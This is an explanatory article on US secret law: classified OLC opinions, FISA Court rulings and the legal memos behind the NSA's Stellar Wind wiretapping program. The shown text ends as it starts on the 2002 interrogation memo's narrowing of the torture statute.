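# Secret law: classified legal interpretations behind US intelligence programs

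## What secret law is and who makes it

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a public law passed in 2001, let the US government obtain business records if they were "relevant" to an authorized terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. Starting in 2006, a court that meets in secret interpreted "relevant" to cover the phone records of nearly every American, and the public did not find out until 2013.

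Secret law is a binding general rule, or an authoritative legal interpretation, that the government withholds from the public. In the United States the phrase mostly refers to the rules officials follow when they watch, detain or kill people, and to legal opinions about what public statutes allow officials to do. It rarely refers to hidden crimes for which an ordinary person could go to prison. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, agencies relied on secret legal opinions to wiretap without warrants, waterboard prisoners, collect phone and internet records in bulk, and kill suspected terrorists far from any battlefield.

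Two bodies wrote the best-known classified legal interpretations. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the Justice Department, issues legal opinions that the executive branch treats as binding. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, rules on applications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

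### Law, secrecy and secret operations

A statute is plainly law, and so is a regulation that requires people to file a tax form, but internal documents are harder to classify. An agency's surveillance guidelines, for example, might list what analysts "shall" do but carry no penalty and give nobody a right to sue. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, would count such guidelines as law if officials treat them as binding and if they set a standard for future conduct. She takes the first condition from judges, who ask whether a document appears binding on its face or whether the agency treats it as binding, and she admits that this test is somewhat circular. She considers any law that the government withholds from the public secret, even if members of Congress have read it.

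Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, uses legal theory to reach a similar conclusion. He considers an internal text law if it sets general rules that the relevant officials regard as binding. The document's label doesn't matter, so a "memorandum" qualifies if it sets such a rule, but not if it only orders someone to carry out a particular action. He counts a FISA Court opinion as secret even when security-cleared lawyers at a phone company have read it, because they are not allowed to share it.

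The law professor Dakota Rudesill uses a looser definition, which covers "legal authorities that require compliance" and that are "classified or otherwise withheld from the public." The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, quoted this wording in a notice of his article *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*. The wording does not require the rule to be general. A classified clause that forbids moving one program from one agency to another would therefore fit Rudesill's definition easily, but Manes's only with some argument. The choice of definition makes little difference for most OLC opinions and FISA Court rulings on whole programs, because they pass all three tests.

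Some people reject the term "secret law." The Federation of American Scientists reported that one view expressed at a 2008 Senate hearing was that "there is no such thing." *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?* (Donesa, 2014), by a former House Intelligence Committee staff member, disputes the term as applied to Section 215. Senator Russ Feingold, however, argued in the Los Angeles Times (*Government in secret*) that binding interpretations by courts and the executive are part of the law, and that a 2003 Justice Department memo on torture was the law the administration followed for nine months. The dispute is partly about wording, since an official who has to obey an OLC opinion is in the same position whether it is called law or advice.

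Secret law differs from a secret operation carried out under a public rule. When a judge seals a search warrant, the suspect does not know that the police are coming, but anyone can look up the rules on when the police may get a warrant. Manes argues that few people object to sealed warrants, but that keeping the law of searches itself secret would be intolerable. Goitein adds that an operation may be over in days, whereas a rule can govern many operations and tends to stay in force because institutions are slow to drop legal positions they have adopted.

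In practice, operational facts and legal interpretations get mixed together. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, four administration lawyers worked out the legal justification under orders not to consult even the Attorney General. The target and the date were operational facts, while the lawyers' view of what the law permitted was a legal interpretation. Goitein's definition covers that interpretation, even though it applied to a single raid, because a standard may govern one action or thousands. It is less clear whether Manes's definition does.

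Secret operations also tend to produce secret law. Peter Shane, a law professor whom Goitein quotes, observes that no sane president claims to be above the law and that every administration works hard to defend controversial actions as legal. So if a secret program conflicts with a published statute, someone in the government, usually at OLC, has probably written a secret opinion arguing that the two don't really conflict.

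### The Office of Legal Counsel

Congress gave the job of issuing legal opinions to the Attorney General, who has delegated it by regulation to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The opinions are binding by custom. Goitein cites a former head of OLC who traced the custom back at least to William Wirt, Attorney General from 1817 to 1829. An agency can ask OLC to reconsider an opinion, but it must follow the answer unless the Attorney General or the president overrules it. In 2015 the head of OLC said that the office gives most of its advice orally or by email, and that this advice also binds the executive branch.

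Agencies' compliance with OLC's advice also has practical causes. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who once worked at OLC, wrote that the office generally will not give advice if it doubts that the agency will follow it, so some of the agencies' good record reflects which cases OLC accepts. The office indexes its opinions and relies on them as precedent from one administration to the next. Morrison found that it later modified or withdrew only 5.63 percent of its interpretations. Many of the questions never reach a judge, because nobody outside the government knows enough to sue. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, likens the way the executive branch treats OLC's final written opinions to the way it treats Supreme Court rulings.

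The outcome then depends on how honestly the office reads the law. The Project On Government Oversight's *Justice Department's "Secret Law" Still Prevalent, Documents Show* reproduces OLC's 2010 guidance, which tells its lawyers to give their best understanding of the law rather than defend what the administration wants, because their advice may be the final word. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, described a strong internal norm of acting like an independent court. Harold Koh, another OLC alumnus, described lawyers eager to please their clients so that those clients keep consulting them. The two accounts are compatible, since the temptation to please clients is the reason the office needs the norm. Goitein argues that secrecy weakens the norm because lawyers who expect no outsider to read their work have less reason to worry about their reputations.

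An OLC opinion also protects the people who act on it. Michael Mukasey, Attorney General under George W. Bush, said that the Justice Department "could not investigate or prosecute" a person for relying on one. Goldsmith calls such a prosecution practically impossible even if the opinion turns out to be wrong. The department would be charging someone for conduct it had told them was lawful. A court may later reject OLC's reading, or the office may withdraw it, but people who acted while the opinion stood remain protected. In Goitein's account, the opinion effectively amends the criminal law for that period. CIA officers called parts of one interrogation memo a "Golden Shield". Agencies therefore have a reason to seek OLC's approval before doing anything risky.

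### The FISA Court

Congress set up the FISA Court in 1978, after a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed widespread abuses by the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from sitting federal trial judges. Their original task was narrow. The government applied to watch one target, and a judge decided whether there was probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

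Only the government appears at a typical hearing, the hearing is closed, and until 2013 the court published almost nothing. Some lawmakers had constitutional concerns about this from the start. Supporters answered that a magistrate who issues a criminal search warrant also hears only one side. Critics replied that a criminal search often leads to a trial, where the defendant can contest it in public, while foreign intelligence surveillance rarely leads to a trial and most of its targets never learn of it. Even a trial may not give the defendant a full chance to contest the surveillance. In *United States v. Daoud* (2014), a federal appeals court held that defense lawyers with security clearances had no right to see the surveillance application against their client.

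Appeals also favor the government. It can appeal a denial to the three-judge FISA Court of Review, but when it wins, the case normally ends. The only other possible party is a company ordered to help, and Goitein knows of just one that challenged an order before 2013. About 670 trial judges and 13 appeals courts may consider an ordinary federal statute before the Supreme Court settles its meaning, whereas a single court that heard only one party settled most questions about FISA. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on a panel of outside lawyers for a second view, though that year's law let it decide that a case did not need one.

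The one-sided procedure worked tolerably well for single wiretaps, but from 2004 the Bush administration asked the court to approve whole programs that the administration had begun on its own authority after September 11. The court approved the bulk collection of internet metadata (data such as the addresses and times of messages, but not their content) and then of phone records. It also briefly authorized warrantless collection of calls and emails between foreign targets and Americans. When one of its judges refused to extend that authority, Congress changed the statute, which led to Section 702 of FISA, passed in 2008. Section 702 allows warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans. The court approves the program's general procedures and no longer rules on each target.

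A FISA court judge who grants a wiretap on one person decides only that case, but a ruling that a statute permits bulk collection sets a rule for tens of millions of people and for every later application. The court's work shifted from individual cases toward such general rulings. James Robertson, who sat on the court from 2002 to 2005, told Goitein that he could recall no written opinions from those years except one in 2002 and the appeal from it. Between mid-2003 and mid-2013, the Justice Department reported dozens of "significant" interpretations of FISA to Congress.

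### Presidents and Congress

Presidents also make secret law through national security directives, which have the same legal force as executive orders. Goitein calculates that the administrations from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama published on average about 16 percent of these directives at the time of issue. Executive orders are published, but OLC has advised that a president who departs from one has simply "modified or waived it" and need not tell anyone. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse got that passage declassified and read it on the Senate floor in 2007. On this reasoning, the published order can remain unchanged while officials follow a different rule.

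Congress has also made secret law. Around the War of 1812, it passed three statutes on disputed territory in Florida and did not publish them until 1818. The modern version is the classified annex to an intelligence or defense bill. Rudesill counted 124 provisions in 68 statutes since 1977 that purport to give classified text the status of law. How much of an annex is law remains in dispute. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the intelligence agencies, conceded in a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists that the classified schedule of authorized amounts has "the legal status of public law." He maintained that the rest expresses the views of Congress, which agencies ordinarily follow as a courtesy.

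### Who in Congress can read the documents

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the most access to secret law. Since 2004, the law has required the Attorney General to give them and the judiciary committees copies of FISA Court opinions that contain a significant interpretation of FISA. In 2008, Congress set a 45-day deadline for providing the copies.

No comparable duty covers OLC opinions. The Justice Department has withheld them even from the committees responsible for the subject by invoking executive privilege, the president's claim to keep internal communications confidential. In 2013, the president reportedly had to personally authorize access before members of Congress could read a memo on the killing of a US citizen, and John Brennan, then the nominee to run the CIA, told senators that such access was "rather exceptional", according to the Project On Government Oversight.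 Bills to make the department report its opinions to Congress failed in 2008 and 2009.

The "Gang of Eight" consists of the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The National Security Act lets a president limit notice of a covert action to these eight in extraordinary circumstances, and administrations have briefed the same people, or fewer, on other sensitive programs. Members of Congress outside the intelligence committees sometimes get permission to read a document in a secure room, typically without staff and without taking copies. They must judge a long, technical legal argument alone and cannot discuss it afterwards with outside experts or constituents.

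Access of this kind also leaves members with little reason to act. Goldsmith argues, in a point Goitein takes up, that the intelligence committees gain nothing politically from fighting the executive in secret, because voters never hear of a victory but would blame the committees for any restriction after the next terrorist attack. Some scholars, including Koh, still favor fuller disclosure to the committees as a workable middle course. This could catch bad legal reasoning, but it would not let anyone outside the committees vote or sue over the result.

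### The Freedom of Information Act and "working law"

On paper, US law already forbids much of this. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It also requires agencies to publish their general rules and "interpretations of general applicability" without waiting for a request. The Supreme Court has said that part of the act reflects a "strong congressional aversion to secret (agency) law." But the publication requirement has exemptions, and agencies use three of them to withhold legal opinions.

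Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Judges defer heavily to the agencies here and almost never overturn a classification. Courts have barely addressed whether legal analysis alone can ever endanger national security. In the few cases on point, judges have accepted that the analysis was too closely tied to operational facts to release. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as the National Security Act's provision on intelligence sources and methods. An agency that relies on it has to show only that the other statute applies, not that disclosure would do harm.

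FOIA's Exemption 5 covers privileged internal documents, including the advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision. Under the working law doctrine, the exemption does not protect a legal position once an agency has adopted it as its operative rule, because the position is no longer just advice. The Supreme Court has held that FOIA calls for disclosure of opinions that embody an agency's "effective law and policy."

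The government has often defeated claims that OLC opinions are working law, even though they seem to fit that doctrine easily. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reasoned that OLC does not make the FBI's policy, so an OLC opinion for the FBI becomes the FBI's working law only if the FBI adopts it. Goitein objects that the court conflated the FBI's decision about what to do with OLC's earlier, final decision about what the law allows. Her argument is stronger on the facts, given how OLC describes its own authority everywhere except in FOIA litigation. Even if courts accepted it, the most sensitive files could stay secret, because the working law doctrine limits only Exemption 5. The federal appeals court in New York has held that the government may withhold a classified OLC opinion whether or not it is working law.

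### How much there is

The fullest public count of secret law dates from 2016, when Goitein used FOIA requests and conversations with officials to estimate how much existed. One OLC chart listed 93 items from 2002 to 2009 on subjects such as detention, interrogation and intelligence gathering. Eleven were drafts or informal notes. The government had disclosed eight of the 82 final documents, which left at least 74 classified. She acknowledges that some of these may only apply settled standards to new facts.

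Her second figure is that at least 20 percent of OLC opinions from 1998 to 2013 were classified (135 classified and 529 unclassified). This is a minimum because OLC's main log of classified opinions omits those in the highest category. So few people are allowed to know about all of them that the office has no reason to keep a complete list. Goitein filled part of the gap from separate lists and assumed the greatest possible overlap between them. If the lists whose duplication OLC could not determine don't overlap at all, the total is 162 classified opinions, or about 23 percent. The counts also omit phone advice that nobody wrote down.

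The Justice Department estimated that 25 to 30 significant FISA Court opinions and orders from mid-2003 to mid-2013 were still classified. Goitein could find at most 19 from the same decade that the government had released. The Attorney General decided which ones counted as significant.

Later disclosures have added some detail but not a new total. The Project On Government Oversight extended the list of unclassified OLC opinions to March 2017 and found 535 since 1998. OLC had blacked out the titles of 215 of them, or about two in five, nearly the same share that another group had found in 2012. The project concluded that the number of classified opinions was unknown. Under a 2021 lawsuit settlement, OLC has since released an index of classified opinion titles from 1974 to 2021. According to Just Security, the subjects include electronic surveillance in Berlin, unauthorized immigration from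 Mexico and presidential succession, and anyone who finds a title there can now file a request for the opinion itself.

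## Justice Department memos for warrantless wiretapping, 2001–2007

In October 2001 the NSA began intercepting some of the international calls and emails of people in the United States without going to the FISA Court. On a plain reading, FISA made this a crime. For more than two years the legal justification came from one lawyer, John Yoo, a deputy at the Office of Legal Counsel, and almost nobody had permission to check his work.

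### What Congress wrote in 1978

Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States. An official who wiretapped without statutory authority faced up to five years in prison. Congress also repealed a 1968 clause stating that it did not intend to limit the president's constitutional power to collect foreign intelligence.

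The House version of the bill had called these procedures the exclusive "statutory" means, which would have left a president room to claim a separate power under the Constitution. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the word. They wrote in their report that they wanted courts to judge such claims by Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

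Congress also let the Attorney General approve an urgent wiretap at once and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit it raised to 72 hours in December 2001. After a declaration of war, the president could wiretap without court orders for 15 days. The negotiators expected Congress to use that time to consider whether the war called for changes to the law.

### The program

The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a review that Congress ordered from the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how the program began. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden replied that it could not under its existing authority, and then listed what would be useful and technically feasible if it had more authority. President George W. Bush first authorized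 the program, code-named Stellar Wind, on October 4, 2001, and renewed the authorization about every 45 days.

The warrantless wiretapping program covered both the content of communications and their metadata. *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists* (Yoo, 2001) describes the first authorization as letting the NSA intercept content if it had probable cause to believe that a party was a terrorist, even if everyone on the call was an American inside the United States. The NSA could collect metadata if at least one party was abroad or if it knew of no party who was a US citizen. The draft of the first renewal limited content interception to communications with one end abroad, but it lowered the standard from probable cause to reasonable grounds. It also added the metadata of any message, even a purely domestic one, that the NSA had specific reasons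 to link to terrorism.

Hayden gathered 80 to 90 employees in a conference room and told them they would do what the president had authorized and "not one photon or electron more," a limit that proved harder to follow than he expected.

### Yoo's memo of November 2, 2001

Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day the White House told him about the program. Yoo had by then written only about hypothetical programs. *Domestic Collection and Stellar Wind* (2016), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, quotes Goldsmith, who later reviewed the file as head of OLC, describing Yoo's October 4 memo as an evaluation of a "hypothetical" program. Yoo finished the first opinion on the real program on November 2, four weeks after the program started. He noted in it that the memo had skipped OLC's usual review because of the secrecy and time pressure.

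Yoo began by conceding that the program was in tension with FISA. He thought the court would probably approve some of it, such as wiretaps on people whom the government had probable cause to consider terrorists, but the president had decided that applying would endanger secrecy. He did not think the court could approve the rest. A FISA application has to identify the target and describe the "places" or "facilities" the target uses, and Yoo doubted that a judge would accept an entire communications network as a facility. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) describes the same difficulty on a page that the government had previously redacted. In 2007 the Justice Department persuaded a judge to accept nearly the opposite of Yoo's view.

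Yoo argued that the program was lawful even if it did not comply with FISA. In his view, the Constitution makes the president responsible for defending the nation and therefore gives him the power to search for foreign threats without a warrant, which Congress could not take away. FISA was only a "safe harbor." A court order guaranteed that surveillance would count as reasonable, but surveillance without one was still lawful if it was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. He wrote that reading FISA as exclusive would be "an unconstitutional infringement on the President's Article II authorities."

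Yoo cited opinions that OLC had written under Presidents Carter and Clinton, as well as several federal appeals court decisions that had allowed warrantless surveillance of foreign agents. Those cases all concerned surveillance from before FISA took effect, so they supported a president who acts when Congress has been silent. *Youngstown* concerned whether a president may act against a statute, but the inspectors general found that Yoo never discussed that case. A year later, in November 2002, the FISA Court of Review gave his defenders better support when it remarked that it took the president's inherent power for granted and that FISA could not encroach on that power. The remark was not necessary to the court's decision, however, and did not settle the matter.

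Yoo then argued that FISA did not forbid the program. Courts try to read a statute in a way that avoids a constitutional conflict, unless Congress has clearly demanded the conflicting reading. Yoo wrote that FISA therefore restricted warrantless national security searches only if Congress had clearly said so in the statute, "which it has not."

This is the weakest part of the memo. The exclusivity clause, the criminal penalties and the repeal of the 1968 disclaimer all look like the clear statement Yoo said was missing. When he did mention the clause, he described FISA as claiming to be the "exclusive statutory means", wording that Congress had considered and rejected. He also left out the provision allowing warrantless wiretaps for 15 days after a declaration of war. His successors thought this omission serious, because Congress had evidently considered war and set a limit. A defender could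 argue that the provision did not literally apply because Congress never declared war in 2001, but that reading would give a president more freedom without a declaration of war than with one.

The Justice Department eventually gave up this reading. In January 2009 Steven Bradbury, then the senior official at OLC, reviewed a 2002 memo in which Yoo had repeated the claim, and wrote that it was "not supported by convincing reasoning."

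The memo's Fourth Amendment section is more careful. Yoo compared international emails to international mail, which the Supreme Court had let customs officers open at the border without a warrant. He admitted that he could find no case extending this rule to electronic messages, that it might not cover phone calls, and that the customs officers had not been allowed to read the letters. He concluded that the comparison worked best for metadata. There he could also rely on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in the numbers they dial.

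To justify collecting the content of communications, Yoo relied mostly on balancing the public need against the intrusion. The Supreme Court has upheld sobriety checkpoints and some drug tests without warrants on this basis, and Yoo argued that no need was greater than preventing another attack. This was a respectable constitutional argument in the weeks after September 11, but it did not satisfy FISA. The Patriot Act, which Congress had passed the week before, required a court order to collect email metadata. Yoo noted this and wrote that Congress could not restrict the president here either. He added that even if FISA's penalties applied, the government could not enforce them against surveillance that the president had directly ordered.

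Only a small circle of people could test this legal reasoning. Goitein argues that secret interpretations of this kind make the published statute misleading to the public. Anyone who looked up FISA in 2002 would have learned that the government needed a court order, while the executive branch was operating under a rule that it did not. The Justice Department first released the memo in March 2011, so heavily redacted that emptywheel's *Newly Released OLC Opinion Reveals How Yoo Relied on Eliminating Fourth Amendment* (2011) could work only from snippets. A fuller version followed in 2018.

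### Who could read the memos

Bush personally decided which Justice Department lawyers could learn about Stellar Wind. Until Yoo left in May 2003, he was the only OLC lawyer who knew about it. Apart from FBI staff, the only others in the department who knew were Ashcroft and James Baker, its counsel for intelligence policy. Jay Bybee, who ran OLC and was Yoo's boss, told the inspectors general that he learned from the press that Yoo had worked on the program. Ashcroft asked for access for his deputy and his chief of staff but did not get it.

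Goldsmith wrote in his 2007 memoir, *The Terror Presidency*, that before he came to OLC, even the NSA's lawyers were not allowed to see the Justice Department's analysis of their agency's program. He also wrote that David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, angrily refused the NSA inspector general's request to see it. NSA attorneys nevertheless supported the program as lawful. Hayden said the Attorney General's signature had assured him of its legality.

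These limits also affected the quality of the legal analysis. An OLC opinion covers only the facts it describes, and Yoo's description of some of the metadata collection was wrong. The people who could have corrected him had not read the memos, and his colleagues at OLC, who would normally have reviewed his reasoning, did not know the program existed. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the program under a misimpression of what some of it involved. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and found that it had contributed to an analysis that was at a minimum factually flawed.

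Secrecy also left the department without the right experts on other questions. Prosecutors may have to give defendants evidence that helps them, and by 2002 the department knew that Stellar Wind could affect terrorism cases. In 2003 it gave the disclosure question to Yoo. No lawyer responsible for terrorism prosecutions had access to the program until mid-2004.

Each renewal rested on a finding that the emergency continued. CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. Tenet's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending the program to the president, and he recalled that a senior White House official had originally supplied it. Later drafters called these documents the "scary memos" and understood that reporting a threat meant the program would probably continue. No director of Central Intelligence refused to sign one. The memos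 may well have been accurate, since the intelligence on al-Qaeda was alarming, but the process was unlikely to produce a finding against renewal.

Of the FISA Court's judges, only the presiding judge knew about the program before 2006. Yoo (2002) wrote to the incoming presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in May 2002 to explain the president's authority. He repeated much of the November memo nearly word for word, but wrote mostly about what a program "would" or "could" do, although the real program had started seven months earlier. He again left out the wartime provision.

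The administration's defenders point out that Congress was briefed. Hayden and his successor at the NSA gave about 49 briefings to members and their staff by January 2007, 17 of them before the press exposed the program in December 2005. Hayden said that no one at these briefings ever suggested stopping. The leaders of the intelligence committees did know, which gives the program more legitimacy than one the White House had hidden from everybody. But the usual limits on such briefings applied. In a July 2003 letter to Vice President Cheney, a copy of which he put in a safe, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting anyone who was.

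Defenders also argue that FISA was too slow. CIA officials described long paperwork and approvals at the highest level, and Hayden believed the program was less intrusive than FISA in one respect, because it usually monitored a target for a much shorter time. These were good reasons to act quickly in October 2001, but they weakened with each renewal, because Congress was in session and repeatedly amended FISA. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the department should have moved the program to FISA earlier, once it had become a permanent tool.

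How much the program helped is also in doubt. Hayden told senators that it would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers. The Justice Department's inspector general found that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. After the government released more of the full report, *New York Times Gets Stellarwind IG Report Under FOIA*, from the freedom-of-information group NFOIC, described intelligence officials struggling to name a specific attack the program had stopped.

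### March 2004

Patrick Philbin, who replaced Yoo as adviser on the program, read the memos in 2003 and had doubts. He persuaded Addington to give Goldsmith access when Goldsmith took over OLC that October. Philbin and Goldsmith found that Yoo had ignored the wartime provision and had not accurately described what the NSA was doing. In December they told Addington and White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales that the program might not survive in its current form. James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, agreed with them once he gained access early in 2004.

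On March 4 Comey went over the problems with Ashcroft, who accepted them. A few hours later Ashcroft was in the hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting Attorney General. The authorization was due to expire on March 11. Gonzales proposed a 30-day extension until Ashcroft recovered, and Goldsmith refused because parts of the program had no legal support. On March 9 Cheney told Comey that refusing to sign would risk thousands of lives.

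The next afternoon Cheney and other officials briefed the Gang of Eight in the White House Situation Room, with nobody from the Justice Department present. Gonzales later said the consensus was to continue, but Nancy Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, three of the Democrats present, publicly disputed this.

That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the new authorization in an envelope. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had rushed there first. According to Comey's testimony, Ashcroft forcefully repeated his legal concerns, said that he was not the Attorney General, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes. FBI Director Robert Mueller arrived moments later and described Ashcroft in his notes as "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed."

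Bush signed the authorization on March 11 without the Justice Department's approval, and Gonzales certified its legality instead. In the new text, Bush explicitly claimed that his powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA. The text also included a reworded description of the disputed collection and a statement that the Attorney General had approved the same activities all along. After Ashcroft complained, the White House removed that statement from later versions.

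Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller each drafted a resignation letter, and Comey believed that Ashcroft and several other senior officials would resign too. Even so, Goldsmith advised Comey on March 12 that Bush's own judgment of the law bound the whole executive branch, so Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller privately that morning. On March 16 Gonzales wrote to Comey that the president had settled the interpretation of the law. On March 17 Bush decided to change the program anyway.

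The 2009 public report refers to the discontinued activities only as "Other Intelligence Activities." The five inspectors general had written a much longer version, all of which was classified at the time, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces Release of Further Declassified Version of Its 2009 Report*. The Justice Department (2015) gave a redacted copy to the New York Times in a FOIA lawsuit, and Savage (2016), in *A massive FOIA case that brought to light large amounts of information*, lists two later rounds in which the government removed more redactions.

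In March 2004, the NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk, but it continued to intercept international calls and emails and to collect phone records in bulk. The internet collection had included records of purely domestic messages with no known link to terrorism, which the authorizations Yoo had quoted did not clearly allow. It had resumed by July, after Kollar-Kotelly approved it under a different part of FISA.

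### Goldsmith's replacement memo

On May 6, 2004, the 108-page *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (Goldsmith, 2004) replaced Yoo's analysis. Goldsmith argued mainly that Congress had authorized the surveillance, rather than that the president could ignore Congress. FISA's criminal penalties do not apply to surveillance that another statute authorizes. A week after September 11, Congress had authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. Because armies have always intercepted enemy communications, Goldsmith read this as authorizing the interception of al-Qaeda's, including inside the United States.

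This was a much better argument than Yoo's. Congress had authorized force only against those behind the attacks, so in practice the theory supported surveillance of al-Qaeda and its affiliates but not of terrorists in general. It could also explain the wartime provision. Congress had meant the 15 days as time to pass a new law, and the administration could say that the authorization of force was that law. After the New York Times revealed the content collection in December 2005, the Justice Department published much of the reasoning in a white paper, with the constitutional claim as a fallback to the statutory one.

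The statutory argument still has problems. The 2001 authorization does not mention surveillance, and Congress amended FISA in the Patriot Act five weeks later, which would have been odd if it thought it had just lifted FISA's limits on surveillance of the main enemy. Gonzales also said in December 2005 that the administration had discussed amending FISA with some members of Congress, who advised that this would be difficult if not impossible. That advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that Congress had already granted the power.

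Supreme Court rulings on detention and military trials gave some support to each side. In *Hamdi* (2004), a majority of the justices agreed that the authorization of force allowed the military to detain enemy fighters, though the law mentions neither detention nor wiretapping. In *Hamdan* (2006), the Court refused to read the same law as overriding the statute on military trials. A federal judge in Detroit ruled in August 2006 that the content program was illegal. An appeals court threw out the case in July 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, since the list of targets was secret. The Supreme Court never ruled on the program.

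### The court orders of 2007 and the new statute

By then the administration had found a judge to approve the content collection. FISA required a judge to find probable cause about the target, and also probable cause that the target was using each "facility" to be monitored. For decades a facility had usually meant something like a phone line. The Justice Department instead proposed that the target was al-Qaeda as a whole and that the facilities were the links carrying traffic into and out of the country. NSA analysts, not the judge, would then decide whether there was probable cause to select each phone number or email address.

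Judge Malcolm Howard accepted this reading of the statute on January 10, 2007. A week later Gonzales announced that the program would operate under the FISA Court, and Bush let the last authorization expire on February 1. To the public, the dispute appeared to be over. But the administration had accepted the court's authority only after the court accepted this secret reading, which Yoo had thought in 2001 was unlikely to succeed.

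The court's approval of the government's interpretation lasted one renewal. In April the application went to another judge, Roger Vinson, who held that FISA's "facilities" were individual phone numbers and email accounts, and that Congress had given the probable cause decision to judges. He reasoned that the government's interpretation would have let the NSA make a decision that FISA was meant to take away from it. At the end of May he approved a more limited arrangement, under which the NSA could add newly discovered numbers and report them to the court afterwards. Officials complained that the extra work was making them lose foreign targets.

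Their complaint had some merit, because much foreign traffic now passed through the United States. Under the statute, the government could need a court order to intercept an email between two foreigners if it did so on a wire in California. The administration took this problem to Congress, which passed the Protect America Act in August 2007. The act removed surveillance directed at people reasonably believed to be abroad from FISA's definition of electronic surveillance, so the government no longer needed individual orders even when the foreigner was talking to an American. Both judges' orders, including the one that prompted the act, stayed classified until December 2014.

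The Protect America Act expired in early 2008. That July the FISA Amendments Act replaced it with Section 702, which put the NSA's procedures under yearly review by the FISA Court. The new act was public, unlike the secret memos, and the inspectors general concluded that it gave the government broader authority to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the content program. Section 702 isn't limited to al-Qaeda or to terrorism.

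Congress also responded to Goldsmith's argument in the 2008 act. It restated that FISA and the criminal wiretap laws were the exclusive means of electronic surveillance, and added that only a statute expressly authorizing such surveillance could create an exception, so a general authorization of military force would no longer be enough.

The act also protected the phone companies that had helped the NSA and now faced about 40 lawsuits. A judge had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been found lawful, even if that finding was wrong. Gonzales had told the inspectors general that the Attorney General's approval mattered partly because it reassured the companies. The companies did not have that approval for the weeks after the hospital visit. The Senate Intelligence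 Committee reported in 2007 that one letter to them for that period cited only the White House Counsel's opinion.

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith in an emergency, had no way to check a classified legal opinion, and would hesitate to help again if they had to pay for the government's mistake. Opponents said the lawsuits were one of the few remaining ways to get a public ruling on the program. A federal judge dismissed the main cases in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in December 2011.

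## Justice Department memos for CIA interrogation, 2002–2009

In March 2002, Pakistani and American officers captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA described as the third or fourth man in al-Qaeda. The agency wanted to interrogate him with methods the military used in its survival schools to prepare its own people for capture. Torture abroad was a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by death if the victim died, so the CIA wanted the Justice Department to state in writing that these methods were not torture. It took the matter to John Yoo, who was still the only OLC lawyer who knew about the NSA's wiretapping.

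### What Congress prohibited

Congress passed the torture statute in 1994 to carry out the UN Convention Against Torture. The definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2003), covers any act by an official that is "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. Congress did not define "severe." It did define severe mental pain, as "prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four acts:

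- inflicting or threatening severe physical pain
- using or threatening mind-altering drugs, or other procedures meant to disrupt the senses or personality profoundly
- threatening imminent death
- threatening to do any of these things to someone else

The 1994 torture statute already defined torture more narrowly than the UN Convention Against Torture did. The Senate had approved the convention in 1990 on the understanding that torture required specific intent and that mental harm had to be prolonged, and Congress copied most of that wording into the statute. The convention also required governments to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment short of torture, but the statute did not make such treatment a crime.

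### How OLC narrowed the words

On August 1, 2002, Jay Bybee, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo to White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales that Yoo had largely drafted. In the memo, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), Bybee and Yoo used dictionaries to define severe pain as pain that is hard to endure. They then looked for the phrase elsewhere in federal law and found it in statutes on health benefits, which define a medical emergency by symptoms, "including severe pain," that would lead a sensible person to expect serious harm to an organ or bodily function without prompt treatment. They concluded that physical pain was torture only if it matched the pain of an injury "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death."

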